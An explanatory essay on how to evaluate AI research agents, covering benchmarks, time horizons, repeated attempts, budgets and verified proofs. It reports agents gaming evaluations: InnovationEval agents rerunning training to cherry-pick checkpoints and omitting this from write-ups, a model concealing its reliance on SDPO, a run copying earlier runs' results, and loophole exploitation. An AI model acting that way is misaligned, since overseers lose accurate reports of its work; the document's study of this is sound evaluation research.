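The rubrics cover both text and images. Experts based each item on something specific in the hidden paper. A text item might concern a method, a number or an explanation, and an image item concerns the evidence in a figure. Each item lists technical details for the judge, GPT-5.1, to look for in the agent's report.

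Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 21.5, the highest of the seven agents. It scored 32.3 in physics but only 5.5 in neuroscience. The developers also tested 17 models in the same simple scaffold, where Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 20.7. Taking the best score from the 17 models on each task would raise the average to only 26.5. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

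The agents' reports looked better than they were. Every agent scored above 70 out of 100 on a separate rating for professionalism, but this rating had little connection with how much of the hidden paper's evidence the agent recovered.

An agent can find the main result and still score badly, as happened on a physics task about how accurately a quantum processor runs random circuits. OpenClaw, running GPT-5.4, found the central trend, that accuracy falls as circuits get deeper, and scored 47 and 40 points on two rubric items, close to the hidden paper's level. But the paper also included several other checks on its estimates, including a model that predicts overall accuracy from the error of each operation. OpenClaw left out that model and did only part of the other checks. Its total was 27.45 points, still the best score of any agent on the task.

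### Why a valid answer can score badly

The scoring rule is meant to treat the hidden paper as a study to compare with, not as an answer key, but the rubric items come from that one paper, and an agent can earn points only by producing something that corresponds to them. The effect shows in the developers' analysis of 280 runs, where one of the three main types of error was a mismatch in experimental design. They define this as a protocol, data processing method, baseline or form of validation that differs from the paper's. Some of those differences are surely mistakes, but others may be reasonable choices that the original scientists didn't make.

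Suppose the hidden paper is about a new training schedule. Its evidence that the schedule works is an ablation, which removes one part of the schedule at a time, and a plot of the error rate during training. An agent might propose the same schedule and test it with twenty pairs of runs, each pair sharing a random seed. That could be better evidence that the schedule lowers the error rate, but the agent would lose the points for the ablation and the plot. The task description doesn't list the analyses in the rubric, so the agent can't know to include these two.

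In the quantum example, the low score seems fairer, because an estimate with several independent checks is more convincing than one without them. A weak study and a sound one that used a different approach can get the same low total. Experts could tell them apart by reading a sample of low-scoring reports without the rubric and judging whether each supports its conclusions. Until someone does this, the average of 21.5 is better evidence of how much of the original papers the agents recovered than of how much good science they did.

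### Hiding the metric instead of the paper

On November 19, 2026, the startup Synthetic Sciences released FrontierML, a compromise between a fixed metric and an open question. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, it has 25 open problems in machine learning, such as training a language model without backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights. An agent has 12 hours and access to H100 processors. It doesn't know how the testers will score its final model or method, so it has to invent its own measure of progress and decide how far to trust that measure.

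This tests whether an agent can choose a good measure of success, which most benchmarks skip. An agent that picks a poor one can spend hours improving something that doesn't matter, and the hidden test will expose the mistake. However, the test can't reward an unexpected discovery, because the testers have still decided what counts as success.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the best average of five models, at 0.523, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. No model reached the level that Synthetic Sciences defines as high performance on any of the 25 problems. The average is hard to interpret because Radar Digital doesn't explain what a score of 1 represents. Synthetic Sciences also has a commercial interest, since it sells research agents (YesPress, *Synthetic Sciences wants to hand every researcher an AI co-scientist*, 2026). Low scores for the leading models don't obviously serve that interest,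 but an independent run would be more convincing. The general finding fits with *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which reports that agents looking for a new training technique achieved at most 15% of the gain from a recent human one.

### What each design gives up

| | Conditions set in advance | Grading by the original authors | Recovery of a hidden paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 15 problems, 135 submissions | 2 questions, 2 main runs (plus 2 pilots and a repeat) | 40 tasks |
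| Risk that the agent finds the answer | Low until someone publishes the follow-up | Low until the authors publish | Higher, because the paper is already public |
| Main cost | Scientists' time for each rubric, then about 14 hours per run | Up to six days and $3,000 of model credits per run, plus an expert review of every paper | Experts' time for each rubric, then automated grading |
| Room for unexpected results | Free choice of method, fixed conditions for success | An expert can credit anything | Little credit for evidence unlike the paper's |

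Contamination is the main weakness of *ResearchClawBench*. The task materials leave out the paper, but a model may have seen it in training or may find it with the web and literature search tools in the simple scaffold used for the 17 models. The scores are low, so probably few agents found and copied the papers. A sudden rise in later scores would be harder to interpret, because newer models are more likely to have trained on the papers.

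Unpublished questions also stop being a fair test once their answers are published. The persona paper became public in July 2026, so an agent with web access could now read its answer. To evaluate a new model fairly, Kirgis and colleagues need new unpublished papers and new graders, which will make it hard to tell whether a higher score reflects a better model, an easier question or a more lenient grader. The problems in *Into the Unknown* can stay useful for longer because they remain open until someone solves them. But its developers have released the agents' papers and trajectories, so a future agent could find earlier attempts at its problem online, including their mistakes.

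The two methods differ most in the work they require when a new model comes out. Once the rubrics exist, running another agent on *Into the Unknown* takes machine time and about half an hour of automated grading per submission. A shadow evaluation needs the experts again each time, and a thorough review may take them days. But the experts can recognise something nobody had planned for. The finding about the style of misbehaviour, for example, did not answer the persona question, and a rubric written beforehand would very likely have had no criterion for it.

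Experts' comments on finished papers can also improve a rubric. *Into the Unknown* suggests turning the weaknesses that scientists notice in these papers into new criteria. The rubrics would then cover more faults, but the older submissions would need regrading before anyone could compare them with new ones.

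## Measuring long projects: time, budgets and repeated attempts

Long research projects are difficult in ways that a short test can't show. An agent may learn only at the end of a long training run that its idea was wrong, and must then decide whether to adjust the idea or abandon it. It also has to change its plan as results arrive and remember why it rejected earlier approaches. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research organisation METR distinguishes this kind of work from a series of short tasks. Solving 1,000 maths problems that take an hour each is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. Debugging a complex system is a long task, because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

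When feedback is delayed, a small mistake can waste a lot of time. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Code started training a model and monitored its log file. The training crashed, and the file stopped changing at 12:57. Between 20:46 and 22:13 the agent checked the file at least six times and noticed that the timestamp was stuck, but it guessed that the output was being buffered and kept waiting. Agents can also persist with a failing approach when they have plenty of money left to try another, as in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues.

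Long projects are also expensive to repeat. Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists costs of $113 to $455 for a single 24-hour research task, depending on the model. At those prices, most evaluators can afford only a few runs, which leaves a wide margin of error.

### What 15 runs can establish

Garikaparthi and colleagues built their benchmark from five papers that received special recognition at leading AI conferences in 2025. They removed each paper's new method from its code but kept the datasets, the evaluation scripts and the older methods used as baselines. The agent had to invent a method that beat the strongest baseline. The tasks included continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones) and explaining a model's predictions about data that change over time. The main agent, which used GPT-5, ran three times on each task, with 12 hours, one graphics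 processor and $10 of model use per run.

It beat the strongest baseline in one of the 15 runs (6.7%). On average it produced valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks, which are mostly the datasets and settings on which the original paper tested its method.

The usual formula for a margin of error works badly with so few successes. It gives a range of −6% to 19% for the agent's true success rate, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ runs, its limits are

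$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 1/15$ and $n = 15$, the centre is 0.155 and the margin is 0.143, so the interval runs from about 1% to 30%. An agent that almost never beats the baseline and one that does so in more than a quarter of its runs could both have produced this result.

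Comparisons between agents are just as uncertain. If a second agent succeeded in four of 15 runs, its success rate would be four times the first agent's. Two equally good agents with five successes between them would show a gap at least that large about a third of the time by chance. With ten successes in 150 runs, the interval would narrow to between 4% and 12%. At Vals AI's listed prices, 150 runs would cost roughly $17,000 to $68,000 per model.

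The interval is also calculated as if the 15 runs were independent, but they were three attempts at each of five tasks. For estimating how the agent would do on other research problems, the sample size is five, and the agent succeeded at least once on one of those tasks. The interval for one task in five is 4% to 62%.

Even the single success depends on the scoring. It came on the task about explaining predictions, whose main metric has two versions. On one version the agent scored 0.589, against 0.448 for the baseline and 0.463 for the method in the original paper. On the other it scored 0.525, worse than the baseline's 0.573. Garikaparthi and colleagues average the 31% gain and the 8% loss to report an 11.5% improvement. If they had required a gain on both versions, the agent would have had no successes, and the interval would still reach 20%.

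Bigger studies tend to spread their runs over many models. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran 153 autonomous attempts to improve the optimiser that trains a small language model, giving each attempt up to eight days and eight H200 processors. The attempts were spread over 18 models, an average of 8.5 per model.

### METR's time horizon

METR gets more out of its runs by combining results from tasks of many lengths. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model would complete half the time. The suite contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them METR hires skilled people to do the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. With the logarithm of human time, the curve is

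$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}.$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.7. Its chance of success is 67% on one-hour tasks and 33% on four-hour tasks. The chance is 80% on tasks of about half an hour, so the model's 80% horizon is about a quarter of its 50% horizon.

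The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent can keep working. METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. METR first reported about 14.5 hours but lowered the figure after it found a mistake in its curve fitting. Metavert also reports that horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (95% interval: 104 to 158 days), which amounts to a sevenfold increase in a year.

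The suite has too few long tasks to keep up with that pace. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for just five of them; the other 26 times are estimates. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, the upper confidence limit was 2.3 times the point estimate.

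Apparent successes on long tasks also need checking by hand. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had to approve before publication, METR (2026) warned that the measured horizon depended heavily on how its staff detected and treated certain runs. The test is therefore least reliable for the models and task lengths that matter most when evaluating research agents.

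METR also says that its tasks differ from most professional work. They are self-contained, have precise instructions and can be scored by a program. Real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with existing code, and often has to satisfy people whose standards a program can't apply. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. The human times come from people new to the task, such as contractors or recent hires. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do half of the jobs that take an experienced researcher 12 hours.

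### Several attempts at the same task

Giving an agent more attempts can raise its score without any change in the agent. MLE-bench, an early example, tests agents on 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle. It reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, with 24 hours and one graphics processor, reached medal level in 16.9% of its attempts. With eight attempts at each competition, it reached that level at least once in 34.1% of the competitions. The 16.9% figure is the relevant one for someone who plans to run the agent once. The 34.1% figure shows how often the agent can succeed if somebody pays for eight runs and can recognise the best.

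If an agent has a probability $p$ of success on a task and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.169$ and $k = 8$, the formula gives 77%, more than twice the real result. It fails because $p$ is an average over competitions of very different difficulty. Extra attempts add little where the agent already succeeds nearly every time or has almost no chance.

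METR found such a split in GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it has an even chance on each task in the mixed group, its average success rate is 50%, and the formula predicts at least one success in eight attempts on 99.6% of tasks. The true figure would be about 67%, because the agent always fails on a third of the tasks. Putting the average $p$ into the formula can never give less than the average of the separate results for each task, because the curve $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as $p$ rises.

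The agent may keep failing some tasks partly because its ideas vary too little. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on continual learning and found the same basic approach in all of them, under names such as SACL, CoSiLoRA and ELoRA. Each method trained a small add-on to the network and penalised changes to the parts that mattered for earlier tasks. If that approach can't beat the baseline, a fourth or fifth attempt will mostly repeat the failure.

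Attempts can also lose their independence when an agent reuses results from earlier runs. When one Claude Code run couldn't generate the data it needed, the agent searched the disk, found folders from earlier runs and copied their precomputed results into its own workspace. An evaluator who counted that run as a fresh attempt would count some of the same work twice.

The formula also doesn't account for the work of finding the successful attempt. On MLE-bench, a hidden test identifies it automatically. If a laboratory has eight papers on the same open question, there may be a high chance that one of them is sound, but somebody still has to work out which one.

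On *ResearchGym*, the agent's best results were much better than its typical ones. Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's score by the score of the original paper's method, so 1 means the agent matched that method. The average was 0.39 across all runs and 0.76 when counting only the best of three runs on each task. On continual learning, the agent's accuracy averaged 30.75%, and its best was 80.42%.

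Even that best result was worse than the baseline already in the agent's workspace, which reached 86.75%. The original method reached 88.01%, so the agent's ratio of 0.91 makes its result look close to human level, but the baseline's ratio is 0.99. On the scale that *MLRC-Bench* uses, where the baseline gets 0 and the best human result gets 100, the agent's best run would score about −500.

Selecting the best attempt by score can hide other qualities too. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions, the best of three attempts for each combination of model and task, and judged only three (1.2%) to be novel. Most of the 252 combined established techniques. Agents that departed from those techniques were more likely to exploit a loophole in the scoring than to find a valid new approach. The discarded attempts could have included original ideas with poor first implementations, so the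 1.2% applies only to the selected solutions.

### More time and more money

RE-Bench compared agents with people under different time limits. Its 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven problems in machine-learning engineering. With two hours per problem, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. The benchmark also reports a human result for 32 hours, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues point out that this was the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, not the result of anyone working for 32 hours. The four attempts usually came from different people, since 61 people made only 71 attempts.

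One person working for 32 hours might have done better, by building on what they learned on the first day, or worse, by sticking with a bad approach that three other people would have avoided. The comparison measures how well people do when each attempt starts fresh. It is weaker evidence about how they handle a long project, where they must also decide when to start again.

Agents don't always benefit from more time. On *ResearchGym*, most of the improvement came early, and scores usually levelled off after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues then resumed the best run for each task with another 12 hours and $10, but the results did not improve, and much of the extra time went on retries. In *InnovatorBench* (2026), however, agents needed more than 11 hours to reach their best performance, so a nine-hour limit would have stopped them too early.

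The time limit can also determine which model ranks first. Bespoke Labs tracked agents over 24 hours on AutoResearchExam, a set of 29 machine-learning research tasks, and found that the order of the models changed depending on when it measured them. Agents can see their validation scores as they work, but the benchmark also uses a hidden test to measure how quickly they find solutions that hold up on new data.

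Similar tasks can have very different computing budgets. A full eight-day run in the Prime Intellect experiment used 1,536 processor-hours. Prime Intellect notes that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol one H100 for less than a day on a related task, or under 24 processor-hours. Two results on seemingly the same problem could therefore differ mainly because one agent had more than 60 times as much processor time.

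Budgets also complicate the comparison of scaffolds on *ResearchGym*. Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex had an average ratio of 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the main agent. But Codex had a newer model and twice as much time and money, so the difference can't be credited to its scaffold. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 also had the larger budget but averaged 0.24, mainly because it produced no valid result on three of the five tasks.

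Since time and money didn't seem to be the main obstacle for the GPT-5 agent, Garikaparthi and colleagues tested whether it lacked good ideas. They gave it a short description of the original paper's central idea, but it still didn't beat the baseline on any task. On a reinforcement-learning task, where a model learns by trial and error, the idea was to generate artificial experience for the model to practise on. The agent described the idea correctly in its plan, but its generator never produced any data, and it scored 71, compared with 4,101 for the original method.

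Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out ideas is a bigger bottleneck than having them. The reinforcement-learning run supports this, but the hints seemed to help elsewhere. On a task on processing materials science text, the ratio rose from 0.49 in the best ordinary run to 0.83 with the hint. Because runs varied so much, we can't tell from a single attempt with a hint how much of such a change is luck.

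A tool for running experiments in parallel made things worse. In one case the agent launched three jobs, saw empty logs, assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. More computing power helps only if the agent can track the jobs it has started.

### InnovationEval and the repeated runs

The clearest case of repeated attempts being mistaken for progress comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Owen and Bye asked whether an agent could independently discover something as useful as a recent human invention. For the comparison they chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Post-training is the stage that improves a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

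Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. They had no internet access and had not seen the SDPO paper. The agents had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop. Owen and Bye then compared the agents' gains over the baseline with the gain SDPO had achieved.

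When they struggled to make progress, both agents began repeating nearly identical training runs, so that lucky runs could make a useless method look better. Their notes show that both recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the metrics, while Sol's did not mention them at all.

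When Owen and Bye excluded the gains from reruns, Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the part of the method that followed the rules, the figure fell to 15%. That drop includes a correction for speed, so it doesn't measure the effect of the reruns alone. Even the 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

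How much an agent can gain this way depends on what it is allowed to pick. Suppose the laboratory tests its new training schedule in five identical runs on four datasets, and the schedule has no effect. Scores on each dataset vary independently from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. If the laboratory reports the run with the best average, the schedule will appear to help by about 0.6 points. If it picks the best run separately for each dataset, the apparent gain doubles to about 1.2 points. Reporting the average of all five runs would remove the bias. Giving the old schedule five runs and picking from them in the same way would also make the comparison fair.

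The write-ups would also have given readers the wrong idea of what the agents had achieved, and no rerun would reveal this. Both described their new mechanisms in detail, although those mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye say the text wasn't directly untrue, but the researchers had to check every result themselves.

Newer models came out before Owen and Bye had finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of SDPO. Its account of the work never mentioned SDPO, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. In a separate test, Fable 5 had the full text of the paper and still fell short of the original result. Knowing the answer was also not enough in the *ResearchGym*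 tests with hints.

InnovationEval covers a single invention, and the two models that were tested fairly are no longer the newest, so it can't show how often agents make discoveries in general. The evidence about the reruns is stronger, because it comes from what the agents wrote while they worked rather than from a small difference in scores.

### Evidence from everyday research work

A company that uses agents every day can observe far more tasks than a benchmark could include, and those tasks are messy in ways that METR's are not. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't mention this work.

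Even a well-documented success can't show how often agents fail at similar work. To measure that, a company would have to record every task it delegates and whether the agent completed it without help.

The resulting success rate would not be directly comparable with a time horizon, because METR times people who are new to a task. A researcher who knows the code well might finish a task in three hours that would take a contractor several days, so a three-hour task in the company's records could be much harder than a three-hour task in METR's suite.

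Unlike benchmarks, field data does not hold tasks constant, because researchers choose what to delegate and change their choices as they gain experience. If they learn to delegate more of what agents do well, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. If they come to trust the agents and give them harder work, the rate will understate the agents' improvement.

This effect could be large. Suppose a laboratory delegates only two kinds of task, and its agents complete 80% of the easier kind and 20% of the harder kind. If the easier kind grows from a quarter of the tasks to three quarters, the overall completion rate rises from 35% to 65%, even though the agents have not improved.

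The laboratory could get a more reliable estimate of progress by saving a random sample of one month's tasks, along with the code from that time, and giving them to the agents it uses six months later. The agents would need the old code because the current version would often contain the answers by then.

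## When the final result is enough, and what a whole-project evaluation must record

Logs, budgets and counts of failed attempts take effort to collect, and some research results can be evaluated without them. If a claim is only about the result, and a reliable check covers the whole claim, it doesn't matter how the result was produced. The clearest examples are in mathematics.

### A proof that a computer has checked

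On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, or matrix. For a matrix with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. In larger matrices, both are sums of the same products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. Those signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of a large matrix quickly. The question was whether the permanent could be calculated quickly too.

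VP is roughly the class of formulas that a computer can evaluate with a manageable number of additions and multiplications, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. "Manageable" means that the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of the matrix size $n$. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that, according to Anthropic's proof, the permanent needs at least

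$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

operations, where $c$ is a positive constant. A fixed power $n^k$ equals $2^{k\log_2 n}$, and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually outgrows $k \log n$ whatever the value of $k$, so no fixed power is enough. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

Both proofs come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the previous ones. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, points out that this certifies the proofs to a higher standard than journals normally demand. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means what the paper says because, as Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) warns, someone could encode a theorem incorrectly and Lean would then verify a different one. For example, if the definition of a computation didn't allow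 it to reuse intermediate results, the theorem would cover only a weaker kind of computation. They only need to read the definitions and the final statement for this, which is much less work than reading the proof. If those are right, evaluators don't need the AI's logs to establish that the theorem is true.

### What the certificate leaves open

Lean can verify a trivial theorem as well as a great one, so people have to judge importance separately. Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP the most important result of the year in his field, for now, but also explained why it doesn't settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The reason is that algebraic computations may be much weaker than ordinary ones. For example, one can easily test whether an algebraic circuit ever produces anything but zero by trying random numbers, while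 the similar question for even very simple logical circuits is as hard as any problem in NP. Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP only from 95% to 96%. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) wants mathematicians to decide what should happen to their subject instead of waiting to find out. Aaronson's introduction to the essay describes this as mathematicians imposing their will about which mathematics is interesting.

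A correct proof may also explain very little. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof had a Lean certificate, but Aaronson's *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026) reported the next day that people apparently understood almost none of the proofs in that release. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She had to ask GPT-6 Astra what the central construction was supposed to achieve, and it answered by combining claims from all over the paper.

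Human proofs can have the same fault. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a difficult manuscript. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He understood the result properly only years later, after helping to write a different proof of it. An evaluator who cares about explanation therefore has to test it separately from correctness, perhaps by asking whether other mathematicians can use the idea elsewhere.

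A certificate also doesn't record the resources the search used or how many other problems the system failed to solve. A system that proves one conjecture in two and a system that proves one in a thousand can produce the same proof. The proof is enough to establish that the theorem is true, but judging how good the system is at proving theorems requires a record of all its attempts.

### When a hidden test is enough

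A hidden test can check a method much as Lean checks a proof. Suppose the evaluator takes the code for the new training schedule, trains models on the old and new schedules for equal times, and measures their error rates on data the agent has never seen. The evaluator then hardly needs the agent's logs to tell whether the new schedule lowers the error rate on that test. Even the unequal training times in the original comparison no longer matter to this result, because the evaluator runs its own comparison.

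The result is still less certain than a proof, which holds no matter how many times the system failed before finding it. The best of a thousand test scores is partly luck, so the evaluator still needs to know how many schedules the laboratory submitted. The test also would not show why the schedule works or whether it would help larger models.

*AutoResearch AI* reaches the related conclusion that autonomy is more credible where research outputs are structured, executable and quick to verify. Claims that depend on long experiments, mixed evidence or ethical judgment rarely have a final test of this kind.

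### Human papers and their missing logs

Judging human papers by the manuscript alone has not worked especially well, as the NeurIPS experiments and the published errors in SPOT showed. Conference reviewers rarely see a human team's logs, so whole-project evaluation arguably holds machines to a higher standard, but that is not a strong reason to judge machines by the manuscript alone too.

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) used an agent to try to reproduce 133 results from the code and data submitted with conference papers, and the organisers raised problems with the authors. The code ran successfully for 48 results, but three of these still needed the authors' attention because the output was incomplete or didn't match the paper. The other 85 attempts failed, but the agent judged that only 17 of those failures called for action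 by the authors. In total, 20 of the 133 results (15%) needed attention. This figure is rough because it rests on the agent's judgment and many of the failures reflected limited time or computing power.

These numbers can't be compared with ResearchArena's, because the conference audit counted individual results and didn't have the authors' full logs. The objection is therefore partly right, since we don't know whether AI papers misreport their experiments more often than human papers do. To find out, the same reviewers would have to inspect the workspaces behind both kinds of paper.

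There are still practical reasons to ask more of agents than of human teams. An agent finishes with its workspace already in place, while a human team may have to assemble its records from several computers and notebooks. An agent can also produce papers much faster than a person can, which gives a developer more chances to submit a lucky one. And a reviewer who doubts a human result can question someone who remembers doing the work and whose reputation depends on the answer.

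### The five levels of claim

How much evidence an evaluation needs depends on what it is supposed to show. The five levels proposed by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues make this explicit. Applied to the training schedule, they look like this:

| Level | Example of a claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface plausibility | The paper reads like competent research | The paper's style and appearance |
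| 2. Task correctness | The schedule lowers the error rate on a particular test | Defined inputs and a check of the output |
| 3. Process-grounded competence | The agent designed and ran a fair comparison | Code, logs and decisions, checked against criteria |
| 4. Human- or utility-calibrated performance | Engineers who use the schedule save computing time | Judgments or outcomes from a defined group of people |
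| 5. Scientific contribution | The schedule advances knowledge of how models learn | Novelty, methods, results, interpretation and validation that meet the field's standards |

The third level requires somebody to check the records against criteria, not just keep logs. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues place BLADE, MLR-Bench and the end-to-end part of AstaBench at this level. RE-Bench reaches the fourth level because it compares agents with human experts under set time budgets. No benchmark in their comparison reaches the fifth, which they describe as a direction for future work.

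The levels describe different claims, and a result doesn't have to pass through them in order. There is a strong case that the proof of VP ≠ VNP reaches the fifth level, although its certificate contains no evidence for the third. Mathematicians accept a valid proof without evidence of how someone found it. Experiments are different because their results can depend on choices that appear only in the code and logs.

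Zhang, Zhou and colleagues say that process records are needed to explain how the stages of a project affected one another, but not always to report a final outcome. A company choosing a training schedule may need only the hidden test result, but a developer who wants to know why the agent's last five schedules failed also needs the records.

### Tests at the handoffs

Kong and colleagues want evaluators to treat every handoff as a checkpoint, and list five things a lifecycle benchmark should test. Researchers have partly measured the first four.

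The first is whether an idea survives implementation. Si, Hashimoto and Yang measured this directly, but their method is hard to repeat for every new system because researchers have to carry out each idea. Asking a language model to predict the outcome takes much less work but is unreliable. In HindSight, a benchmark listed by Kong and colleagues, models' novelty ratings had a correlation of −0.29 with the ideas' later impact.

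A whole-project evaluation must also record whether the work uses the literature faithfully. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe CiteAudit, a tool that checks whether references exist and have the right details. Its precision fell from 0.947 on generated references to 0.749 on real ones, so a test on generated references alone would have overstated its precision in real use. BibAgent goes further by retrieving passages from the cited source to check whether they support the sentence. But its test set, MisciteBench, contains 6,350 wrong citations and no correct ones, so it can't measure how often BibAgent would wrongly flag a correct citation.

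Kong and colleagues note that a result may appear in a preprint, a conference paper and a longer journal article, each with different details. An agent can take a number from one version and cite another, so a reader who follows the reference won't find the number. All these checks start from the references a paper includes, so they would not have caught the ResearchArena paper that failed to mention ShapleyPipe.

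For the third handoff, from evidence to claims, evaluators already have the AstaBench judge and the checker built by Alfaqeeh and colleagues. The fourth test is whether authors make the revisions they promised reviewers, which researchers have measured on a large scale. The fifth is whether slides keep the paper's claims and limits. There is no established measure for this, although poster quizzes come close. An evaluator could list the paper's main claims and limits and mark each as kept, changed or missing in the slides.

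### How often authors keep their promises

The figures on broken promises at ICLR 2025 that Kong and colleagues cite come from *Commitment Checklist* (Chen and Gurevych, 2026), which collected 7,192 papers with their reviews and the authors' replies. A language model extracted every explicit promise to add, change, clarify or release something, 84,739 in total. A model then judged whether the authors had kept each promise, based on the promise itself, the review comment that prompted it and the final paper.

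It classified 75.9% of the promises as kept. At EMNLP 2024, a conference on language technology, the figure was 72.9% of 4,320 promises. Missing experiments or comparisons were the largest group of broken promises at ICLR (28.1%), followed by missing discussion or limitations (16.5%). Unreleased code or data accounted for 4.8%. Chen and Gurevych consider about 60% of the broken promises serious for the paper's scientific quality, and most of the rest concern things like typos, layout and extra figures.

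The 24% overall rate of broken promises is less certain than the size of the sample suggests. Chen and Gurevych had people annotate 600 of the promises, then tested how often other judges accepted those answers. Three language models accepted between 74% and 78%, and other people accepted only 73%. A judge that is right 75% of the time, whether or not the authors kept their promise, would report a quarter of all promises as broken even if the authors had kept every one. Real errors are probably less evenly spread, so this doesn't mean that authors broke almost no promises, but the true rate could be well below 24%.

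The ICLR sample also appears to include rejected papers, because 7,192 is far more than the conference accepted. Researchers whose paper was rejected had no final version to prepare and may have saved the promised experiments for their next submission. Even those whose papers were accepted can have good reasons for leaving something out. Chen and Gurevych mention experiments that turned out to be uninformative, and argue that authors should say so openly.

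They propose giving authors an automatic checklist of their promises before the final deadline, which would cost about $0.03 per paper at EMNLP. They think 75% accuracy is good enough to spare most authors excessive false alarms. That seems optimistic, since at 11.8 promises per ICLR paper, about three verdicts per paper would be wrong. But they also want authors to be able to contest a verdict, and a list with a few mistakes could still be useful as a reminder.

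An evaluator with access to the workspace can check more thoroughly whether an agent kept its promises. If the agent promised to test the schedule on a second model size, the workspace should contain the new runs. Chen and Gurevych's judge saw only the final paper, so it would have accepted a convincing description of an experiment that never took place.

### Is the full benchmark still missing?

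Kong and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no benchmark covers the full chain from idea to presentation while keeping its artifacts traceable. They mention early attempts at lifecycle evaluation, including *ResearchClawBench*, but that benchmark supplies the research question and ends with a report.

Later work has strengthened parts of the chain. *RECLAIM* (September 2026) tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of published papers, and the October conference audit checks results with the help of their authors. Both start from a finished paper. *Into the Unknown* and ResearchArena cover more of a project, but not slides. None of these tests contradicts the statement by Kong and colleagues.

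The study of implemented ideas, the citation tests and the audit of promises each used different projects, so combining their results can't show how one error carries through several stages. An evaluator could start by extending projects that already have public records, such as ResearchArena's, and have the agents answer reviews of their papers, make the promised changes and prepare slides.

### A scorecard for the training schedule

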